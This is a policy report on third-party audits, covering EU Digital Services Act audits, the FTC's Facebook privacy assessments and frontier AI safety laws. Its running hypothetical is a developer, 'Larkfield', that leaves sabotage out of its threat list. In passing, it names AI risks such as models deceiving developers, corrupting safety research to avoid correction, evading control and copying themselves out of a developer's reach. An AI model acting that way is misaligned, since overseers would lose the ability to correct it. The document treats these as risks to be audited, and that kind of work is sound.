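The European Union already imposes on some technology companies many of the duties that the model rule would impose on AI developers. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), any online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. The company must also hire an independent auditor to report on whether it has met this and its other duties under the Act. Most auditors have used ISAE 3000, so their reports show what accountants do when a client has assessed its own risks.

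The regime now also covers an AI developer. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists ChatGPT among the services the European Commission added in August 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). A service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. The first report on ChatGPT should therefore be ready by about the end of 2027.

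### Who sets the criteria

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Its articles on criteria and methods share many concepts with ISAE 3000, though they do not name it. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, gather sufficient and reliable evidence, and assess compliance against criteria. A misstatement can be an error or an omission.

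Before the audit begins, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information. For each legal duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has comments on those benchmarks, the conclusion is positive with comments.

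This last rule departs from ISAE 3000. If a benchmark left out something users need to know, ISAE 3000 would require an accountant to get it changed or decline, whereas under the regulation the same accountant could give a positive conclusion and add a comment.

The audit industry wanted platforms' benchmarks to have this role. Deloitte told clients that the final rules had removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own, a change that many audit providers and platforms had requested. Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, wanted the Commission or an independent body to write common criteria, and thought auditors should use each platform's own until then. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, used the lack of criteria to argue for a narrower audit, saying the first audits should leave out any duty that the law had not defined in enough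 detail. The Commission did not accept this argument, and the regulation requires an audit of every applicable duty.

Holznagel reads the regulation differently in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act itself, so a platform's benchmarks can supply measurements compatible with the Act but cannot determine what it means. Otherwise the auditor would be checking whether the platform had followed its own interpretation. Holznagel probably has the better legal argument, because a delegated regulation cannot narrow the law it supplements. But the rule on positive conclusions with comments gave auditors a plausible reason to defer to their clients.

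Auditors deferred heavily to the platforms. For Facebook, the accounting firm EY used the words of the Act as its criteria and added "Management's definition" where Meta had supplied one. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold started at seven infringements in a year. Holznagel found no instance in which EY interpreted the Act in substance or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

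Another of these definitions left a large gap in the rule against showing advertisements based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared four of the first audit reports and found that Meta's report defined reasonable certainty by the age a user had stated. If 300 of the 1,000 children on a platform claimed to be adults, the platform could show profiled advertisements to all 300 and still pass an audit that used this benchmark.

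### The results of the audits

The first audits covered 19 services, and their reports came out in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 17 of the 19 reports used ISAE 3000. The exceptions were the reports on X and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. KPMG itself audited some of the platforms, including TikTok, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

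Eighteen of the 19 reports, all but Wikimedia's, contained at least one negative conclusion, but a report with a negative conclusion does not necessarily give a negative overall opinion. The table shows the overall opinions for both years, using the percentages and counts in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
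| Services in the study | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments on single duties | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions on single duties | 11% | 6% |

The first-round split between "negative" and "no opinion" may be off by one, because KPMG's earlier study lists three services (AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram) with a disclaimer or no opinion.

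The overall opinions look much harsher than the conclusions behind them because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed one of 80 duties would get the same overall result as a platform that failed all 80. The figures for individual duties are therefore more informative, and they show that auditors approved most of what they examined.

Auditors were toughest where the law gave them something definite to check. In the second round, they assessed whether platforms promptly told people about decisions on reported content and how to challenge them, and 43% of those conclusions were negative. Auditors can check this duty by sampling notices and looking at the dates. Very few conclusions on systemic risk were negative.

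| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify people of decisions, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

KPMG attributed the many comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective interpretation of the two articles, and called for more guidance. Auditors probably commented in many cases because they had no firm standard by which to fail a platform, though platforms may simply be better at assessing risks than at sending notices.

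The reports also contain evidence of unsuitable criteria. In the first round, KPMG listed benchmarks that were not "unambiguous or testable" among the recurring reasons for positive conclusions with comments. Such benchmarks are unlikely to meet the reliability requirement in ISAE 3000, but the auditors did not treat them as a reason to refuse and only made a recommendation for the following year.

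Other comparisons found the inconsistency such criteria would produce. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let users declare commercial content. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they apparently interpreted the duty differently. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

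### How auditors handled the choice of risks

The duty to identify systemic risks is the closest equivalent to an AI developer's choice of threats. The regulation requires the auditor to assess how the platform identified its risks and "whether the risks are appropriately identified". An auditor who noticed that a platform had ignored a serious risk could therefore cite this provision to support a negative conclusion, without arguing about completeness.

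Albert found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) that only one auditor in the first round, FTI Consulting, gave any negative conclusion on assessing or reducing systemic risks. FTI audited X and found basic gaps in how it had assessed the effects of its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their reach, which it counted only as a way of reducing risk. FTI objected that X should also have considered whether the policy created risk.

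FTI's report on X examined the client's risk assessment more closely than any other report did, without relying on the accountants' suitability test. It was one of two reports that did not use ISAE 3000. The other, on Wikimedia, was the only report with no negative conclusions. Two reports are too few to compare standards, and X may have complied less well than other platforms.

The accounting firms mostly checked procedure. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and Google's reasons for the probability and severity it had assigned to each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned any of these or formed its own view of YouTube's risks. EY also declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms, which is a large exclusion because YouTube chooses videos by algorithm. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording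 elsewhere.

Their recommendations were procedural too. A platform must do an extra risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. In at least three reports, on AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when to do this. Albert points out that the auditors could have considered whether a particular new feature should already have had an assessment. That would have required their own view of what "critical impact" meant.

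An auditor who treated Larkfield the same way would check that it had a written procedure for choosing threats, had scored each for probability and severity, and had matched each to a safeguard. Larkfield could pass without mentioning sabotage. The auditor might suggest a clearer policy on adding new threats.

A platform can also name a risk but leave out its own part in it. X was under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, had allegedly made of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features could make such images cheaper to produce. But it wrote mostly about images made elsewhere, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). An auditor who checked only whether the assessment mentioned synthetic images would find that it did.

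X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second. The Act does not require a platform to keep the same auditor, and a change can protect independence, but X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to say less.

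In the third round, still coming out in December 2026, one auditor responded more firmly to its client. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. By then the Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies were comparing their practices with them. The guidelines are not binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* suggests that platforms could use them as benchmarks and auditors could challenge any departures. The Pornhub audit is some evidence that outside criteria make it easier for an auditor to disagree with a client, although FTI had already disagreed with X before the guidelines existed.

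### Investigations as a reason to give no conclusion

In the first round of audits, auditors disclaimed conclusions on systemic risk for four services that the Commission was already investigating: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY wrote that the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence, and that it had therefore been unable "to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to form an opinion".

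EY's stated reason concerned the evidence, not the criteria. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work, but EY was concerned that the Commission might have information that EY lacked.

This approach follows guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. It has some merit, because a formal investigation is a more specific warning than the general possibility that somebody has better information. An auditor who approves a platform just before the Commission fines it could also face legal trouble. But Holznagel found nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating.

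The practice leaves readers without an auditor's view where they have most reason to want one. In the first round, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's risk assessment. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the "rabbit hole" effect, in which its feed keeps recommending similar and possibly harmful videos (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). The finding may not cover exactly the same period as KPMG's audit, but it concerns the kind of gap that an audit of the risk assessment should look for. The public waited about two years after the first reports for an official view.

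Auditors also disagreed about what to do when a duty could not yet be tested. The Act gives users access to out-of-court bodies for settling disputes, but the Commission had not yet published its list of them. Zalando's auditor disclaimed a conclusion on the dispute-settlement article. Other auditors left similar duties out of scope, or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had done what it could. A reader comparing the reports might think Zalando had a problem the others had avoided.

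Solarova and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the four reports they reviewed. KPMG admitted it could not get enough evidence on whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the period, and TikTok got a worse result. EY wrote that it had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguished minors from adults, gave no accuracy figures, and reached a positive conclusion. Four public reports, without their confidential annexes, are weak evidence of a general pattern. But if clients do get worse results when auditors are candid, they have a reason to prefer less candid auditors.

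### Whether the framework held

Shea Brown of BABL AI, a company that trains and certifies algorithm auditors, draws a more favourable lesson from these audits. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that people working on AI assurance should stop reinventing rules on independence, evidence and reporting, because ISAE 3000 already has them. Brown says the Commission explicitly modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000, which produced a coherent structure that practitioners understood. BABL AI had lobbied for this approach, so Brown is not a neutral judge of the result.

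Brown thinks the difficulty came from a failure to develop criteria, not from a failure of the assurance framework. Most of the duties were procedural, such as having a risk management process and following stated policies, and the large accounting firms could handle those. But criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved were "largely absent", so auditors had to construct them from the law and from each firm's own tests of sufficiency.

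The results support much of Brown's diagnosis. Auditors gave many negative conclusions on notices and few on systemic risk, as one would expect if they had clear criteria only for notices. Brown recommends that researchers, lawyers and standards bodies write criteria for safety, fairness and robustness that meet the five requirements of ISAE 3000. Brown also wants guidance on how many outputs to sample from a system that behaves differently each time, and auditors who understand both assurance and AI.

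However, the suitability test is part of the framework. If technical criteria were largely absent, a firm applying the test strictly should have obtained better criteria, declined the engagement or disclaimed a conclusion for that reason. The firms did disclaim many conclusions, but mainly because of investigations or a lack of evidence. The framework may have worked for organising the work and the reports, but there is little sign that it stopped firms from proceeding without suitable criteria.

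The firms used criteria for procedures to support a broader claim about compliance. Brown could reply that they had suitable criteria only for procedures and sensibly confined themselves to those, which would be a good answer if their conclusions had been confined to procedures too. A conclusion that YouTube followed a documented process for scoring its risks would be accurate and fairly modest. But under the regulation, the auditor must conclude whether the platform "has complied" with the duty to identify and assess its risks, so a positive conclusion means that it has. Larkfield would likewise be using process criteria to support a broader claim if it offered a report on its method as assurance about sabotage.

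### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case accusing Facebook of deceiving users about the privacy of their information. The 20-year settlement order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the early assessments under the AICPA's attestation standards, so the US version of the suitability test applied.

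The order required Facebook to put named employees in charge of the programme, identify foreseeable privacy risks, design reasonable controls to address them, and oversee its service providers. Facebook chose the specific controls, and PwC assessed them against the programme as Facebook's management had described it. The FTC had to approve the assessor but did not write a detailed list of what to test.

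PwC concluded that, for the two years to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. Facebook had learned in December 2015, during that period, that an academic had passed data from a personality quiz to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this might have affected up to 87 million people. The quiz had collected most of the data during the previous assessment period, and the assessment for that period contained no warning either.

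PwC had noticed a related weakness. In 2018, Facebook told Senator Ron Wyden that PwC's first assessment had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether certain device makers followed its rules on user data. PwC had still reached a favourable overall conclusion, which appeared in the public version of the report, but the finding was blacked out.

In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. According to its complaint, Facebook did not screen app developers before giving them access to users' data, and it enforced its rules inconsistently, often depending on how much money a developer brought in. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order that considerably changed the assessor's work.

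| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and an independent privacy committee of the board |
| Basis for findings | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, without relying mainly on management's statements |
| Weaknesses | No express duty to identify gaps | An express duty to identify gaps and weaknesses |
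| Contact with the board | None required | Quarterly reports to the privacy committee |
| Controls | Mostly left to Facebook | More of them specified, including oversight of outside apps and privacy reviews of new products |

The new duties seem to have made a difference. In May 2023, the FTC announced that the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it considered the risks to the public substantial. The scandal had also made everyone involved more alert, which may explain part of the change. But an assessor with an express duty to look for gaps has much less room to accept management's description of the programme and test only what it contains.

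With these changes, the FTC specified more of the content, required the assessor to look for gaps, and limited reliance on what the company said about itself. It did not rely on the assessor to notice that the criteria were incomplete and refuse the work. An equivalent AI testing order for Larkfield would name sabotage as a risk to test for and require the verifier to look for other risks that Larkfield had missed.

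### Refusals that leave no trace

Cases where the suitability test failed are much easier to find than cases where it worked, because refusals and objections happen in private. If a firm accepts vague benchmarks, researchers can find them in its report.

Suppose 23 platforms each look for an auditor, and all 23 eventually publish a report.

| What happened in private | What the public sees | Did the test work? |
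|---|---|---|
| Every platform's first choice accepted at once | 23 reports | Impossible to tell without examining the criteria |
| Ten firms objected, and those platforms improved their benchmarks | 23 reports | Yes |
| Ten firms refused, and those platforms found more lenient auditors | 23 reports | It worked at ten firms but did not stop the engagements |

A count of published reports therefore cannot show how often auditors refuse. The auditors' identities cannot show this either. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, but other firms may have declined because they lacked staff, had conflicts of interest or disliked the criteria, and some may never have been asked.

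A missing report is equally weak evidence that an auditor refused. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had to be audited in the second round but had not published reports by December 2025. An auditor might have refused, but either company might also have started late, disputed the findings or missed the deadline.

A small change to the DSA rules could provide better evidence. A platform must already attach its agreement with the auditor to the audit report, and the report must state any changes made to that agreement during the audit. The same annex could list the firms that declined the work after seeing the benchmarks, with their reasons. It could also include the benchmarks the platform first proposed, so that readers could see what an auditor's objections had changed.

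Because the FTC had to approve Facebook's assessor, it could have required the company to name every firm it had approached and explain why any had declined. No authority has that role in voluntary AI engagements. A professional regulator could inspect accounting firms' records of declined work and publish totals without naming clients, but its inspections would not cover evaluators outside the profession.

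## Laws, codes and standards that name the AI risks to be covered

If a law or a recognised expert body lists loss of control among the risks a developer must assess, a firm that objects to Larkfield's plan can cite that list instead of defending its own view.

But a published list can also help Larkfield, because practitioners presume that established criteria are suitable. Suppose Larkfield adds sabotage to its plan but leaves out the manipulation of voters, which the law's list also omits. An election authority might care more about manipulation than about anything the report covers. The firm would then have to explain why the legislature's list doesn't suit the election authority, whereas without the law Larkfield would have to persuade the firm that its own list was suitable.

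The protection Larkfield gets from the presumption depends on what it claims. If Larkfield claims only to have assessed the risks that a statute names, the statutory list is close to ideal. If it claims that its model "poses no severe risk", the firm can ask whether readers would understand "severe" as the legislature defined it.

A list of risks is also only part of the criteria. It doesn't specify how to test for loss of control or which score is dangerous. The EU code and the state laws in the table leave those thresholds largely to developers. A developer that follows an official list therefore still needs specifically developed criteria for everything else.

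| Law or code | Risks it names | May a developer leave one out? | Is an outside check required? | Established criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Not if it has signed | Yes, outside testing, with exceptions | Probably, for the list |
| California, SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Probably not | No | Yes, for the list |
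| New York, amended RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Probably not | No | Yes, for the list |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | Probably not | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | Yes, for the list |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | Does not apply | No | Not yet |
| Virginia, 2026 study | None | Does not apply | No | No |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for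 other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

This list is the most useful one for a verifier who wants to refuse Larkfield's plan. The Code's description of loss of control includes deception by a model and resistance to changes in its goals, which comes close to sabotage. Unlike the American laws, the Code also names manipulation. A signatory may do less testing if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, but it can't drop any of the four risks for lack of a convenient test.

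Signatories also agree to have qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model is similar to a safe one or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The outsiders' work is closer to a direct engagement than to attestation, so a signatory could meet this commitment without asking anyone to attest to its whole risk report.

The list has a good claim to be established criteria. The experts published several drafts and took comments from many organisations, and the Commission then approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the AI Act. A verifier could use the Code as evidence of what experts consider important, but the company could answer that it had chosen another way to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies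 began in August 2026, so departing from the Code now carries more risk than it did in the first year.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York later amended its RAISE Act, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027, to follow a similar model. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of its heavier duties begin in January 2028.

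The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
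- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California uses the same definition. New York's is at least close, although law firms disagree about its casualty threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold as 100 people, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the thresholds in New York's amended Act and the Illinois Act closely aligned. The version that New York's legislature first passed used 100, so Levi and colleagues may be describing the older text. The difference hardly affects which threats a developer has to consider.

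The definition would help a firm that wanted Larkfield to cover sabotage, because a model that corrupts safety research to avoid correction is arguably evading its developer's control. The Illinois Act also requires a developer to describe in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

But the definition leaves out much that matters to customers. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, and the failure contributes to three deaths and $40 million in losses. The hospital would consider that severe, but the incident falls far below both thresholds. The definition also excludes manipulation and risks from information already available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Larkfield could cite each of these limits to defend a narrow plan. A firm should answer that the legislature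 was deciding when to regulate developers, not what a hospital needs to know before buying.

None of the three laws clearly forbids a developer from setting thresholds for only some of the listed risks. In Illinois, a framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The better reading is that the framework has to address every kind of risk in the definition, or at least explain why one is not foreseeable and material for that model. Larkfield's lawyers might argue that two thresholds are enough, because the Act doesn't say that each kind of risk needs its own. On either reading, a framework that never mentioned loss of control would be hard to defend.

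California and New York don't require an outside audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. In those two states, a verifier might therefore never review a narrow framework.

### What an Illinois auditor would have to check

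From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Larkfield might be too small to qualify. If it did qualify, it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to get an audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

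The law changes what a firm can do when it finds Larkfield's threat list incomplete. In a voluntary engagement, the firm must get the list changed or decline the work. In an Illinois audit, the statute provides the main criteria, and Larkfield's framework becomes part of what the auditor examines. If the framework omits loss of control, the auditor can accept the work and report the omission as a material deviation. The developer must publish a copy of that report within 30 days, with permitted redactions. The public would learn more from the report than from an unannounced refusal.

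The NYU Stern Center describes the audit as a check that developers have followed their own published frameworks, which doesn't require an auditor to judge whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are adequate. That is largely right, but the audit covers every requirement in the relevant section of the Act, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have reason to examine a claim of "no severe risk" from a developer that had never tested for sabotage. The developer could rely on an exception for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would be easier if it had disclosed the missing test.

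A vague framework could still make the audit useless. The NYU Stern Center gives the example of a developer writing that it "may also solicit external expert input". An accountant would call this an unsuitable criterion, because the developer meets it whether or not it consults anyone, so no auditor could find a breach. The Act requires developers to describe their approach to ten matters but doesn't say how precisely, so an audit firm should probably ask for more precise wording before it agrees to the audit.

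The Act gives an auditor better access than most evaluators have had. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the Act doesn't require the developer to disclose which firms turned the work down.

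The Act also doesn't require any particular firm to accept an engagement. The exception in ISAE 3000 for engagements that a practitioner must accept by law therefore wouldn't apply, and an accounting firm could still refuse if it found that a precondition wasn't met.

### The objection that no standards exist

Technology trade associations opposed the Illinois audit because they thought nobody could carry it out. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for NetChoice that the bill required audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" when no such standards existed for frontier model safety. The bill also set no standards for what audits should assess and no system for certifying auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar complaint about practicality when it asked the governor to veto the bill (*Veto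 Request Illinois SB 315*, 2026).

Part of this objection is too strong, because accountants can use their existing attestation standards to report on whether a company has complied with a law. But the Act's wording is awkward, because in American accounting "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for audits of financial statements, which are separate from attestation standards such as AT-C 105. An accounting firm would probably use the attestation standards anyway, but auditors from outside the profession might argue that the suitable-criteria test doesn't bind them.

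Bos is more persuasive about vague terms. The definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on "meaningful" human oversight, and Bos asked whether a person would have to review every decision, every tenth decision or none. Two auditors could answer differently, which is a problem of reliability. Bos's criticisms of a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and of a definition of child safety risk, are weaker because neither provision appears in the Act's definitions or its section on frameworks. The Senate had amended the bill five days before the testimony, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the House then passed it by 110 votes to none without further amendment.

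The NYU Stern Center answered that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, which is some evidence that the largest developers think they can comply, though they can also afford audits more easily than smaller competitors. The Illinois law could also face federal resistance. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws regulating AI developers.

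### Independent verification organisations

Other state proposals focus on who may check AI systems. Their supporters want states to approve "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets safety standards.

California enacted the fullest version in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. A state agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits. These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measured whether a model could help make a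 weapon would arguably not be conducting a covered audit.

According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required each certifying organisation to explain how it would deal with specific high-impact risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models acting autonomously or copying themselves out of their developer's control. It would also have given developers some protection in court if one of these organisations had certified their model. The legislature removed both parts.

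The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, names no risks and doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A court may consider an audit performed under the chapter's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. An organisation seeking designation must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and show that it can assess risks and identify suitable metrics. This gives a verifier a published method to cite when a developer asks for narrower testing. But the method would be the verifier's own, and the state's approval of the organisation wouldn't by itself give accountants a reason to treat it as established criteria.

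The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If those groups agreed on a list of threats after public consultation, the list could become established criteria. But the groups might equally agree on a short list, since each company's engineers would know which tests their own model was likely to fail.

A Virginia bill would have created a similar scheme, with a state licence for verification organisations, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The version that became law in April instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to consider, among other things, the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them,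 what standards exist for reducing them, and what other states do. Those standards concern preventing personal injury and property damage, which would cover harm from a faulty medical chatbot as well as a catastrophe.

The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026, but by early December there was no clear sign that it had come out. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published four days before the deadline, legislators were expected to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process worked as intended. Until then, a verifier in Virginia can't cite the study as a list of risks or as a reason to refuse.

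### What accountants' own criteria cover

The accounting profession has begun to write material on AI, mostly for ordinary business systems. In 2023 Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, issued PS 861, a standard for voluntary audits of AI systems. It builds on ISAE 3000 and covers ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. A bank could use it to obtain a report on a system that scores loan applicants. The criteria would probably count as established for that kind of report, because a professional body wrote them and consulted on a draft. But they don't name biological weapons or sabotage, so they wouldn't be suitable for supporting a claim of "no severe risk".

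A joint paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada also discusses the operational risks to users from errors and inconsistencies, and qualities such as explainability and fairness, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. The paper identifies the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles to AI assurance. It warns that without such criteria, readers may each interpret a conclusion differently or misunderstand it.

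Under the paper's proposal, the responsible party or the client could select the criteria, and the client should determine that they are appropriate for its purposes. This follows the older American standard, but it does little about omissions when one developer is both the responsible party and the client. In that case, the suitability test is the main protection for users.

Accountants working on AI expect the client to take the lead in naming risks. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the work begins. The vendor considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. She also predicts that, without a national standard, many narrow criteria for particular industries and technologies will become best practice. If so, a developer could eventually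 defend a narrow plan by pointing out that everyone else used the same one. Common use alone wouldn't make the criteria established, though a recognised body might later adopt them.

The AICPA's newest project may go further. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is developing an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm that works on insurance for AI. The certification is being piloted, and a full launch is expected in early 2027. The company already publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which mainly covers business concerns such as privacy, security and reliability but also includes safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. If the new certification uses that standard, it will address some severe threats. A hospital would still learn little from safeguards against misuse about whether a model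 might sabotage its developer's research, and a certificate for an agent doesn't cover everything the underlying model could do.

### AEF-1 and the evaluator's choice of scope

Evaluators outside accountancy have their own standard, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent organisations that includes METR. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and the transparency of its work.

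Those conditions can help an evaluator resist pressure over its methods and findings, but they probably don't protect its choice of which threats to test for. Suppose Larkfield hires an evaluator to test only for biological misuse, gives it excellent access and lets it publish whatever it finds. The evaluation could be fully independent within that scope and still leave sabotage untested. An evaluator that wanted a wider scope would have to negotiate it in the contract or refuse the work.

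AEF-1 also contains no list of threats, so it doesn't provide criteria for judging whether a model is safe. A practitioner could use it to assess a different claim, such as that an outside evaluation met stated conditions of independence. That claim would help a reader of Larkfield's report who wondered whether the biological tests were trustworthy, and it would pass the suitability test more easily than a claim about severe risk.

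### Existing standards or new institutions

Brown of BABL AI, who wants AI assurance to use the existing rules, thinks Virginia's questions (who is competent to verify, against what, and with what evidence) match the structure of ISAE 3000 almost exactly. On this view, legislators should start from that structure instead of building a parallel one.

Brown also distinguishes this work from certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can hold that certificate and still deploy a hiring system that produces biased results, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how a particular system behaves. For the same reason, Larkfield couldn't use such a certificate to support a claim about sabotage.

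Brundage and colleagues want institutions that accountancy doesn't now provide for AI. They propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors, and the government would have to give final approval to its standards. Auditors could define the criteria themselves and adjust the scope when problems emerge during the work. Audit findings would lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stopped being true. If a developer released a substantially changed model every two months, five more models could appear before the next yearly audit, and a reader of the old report might not know that it no longer applied.

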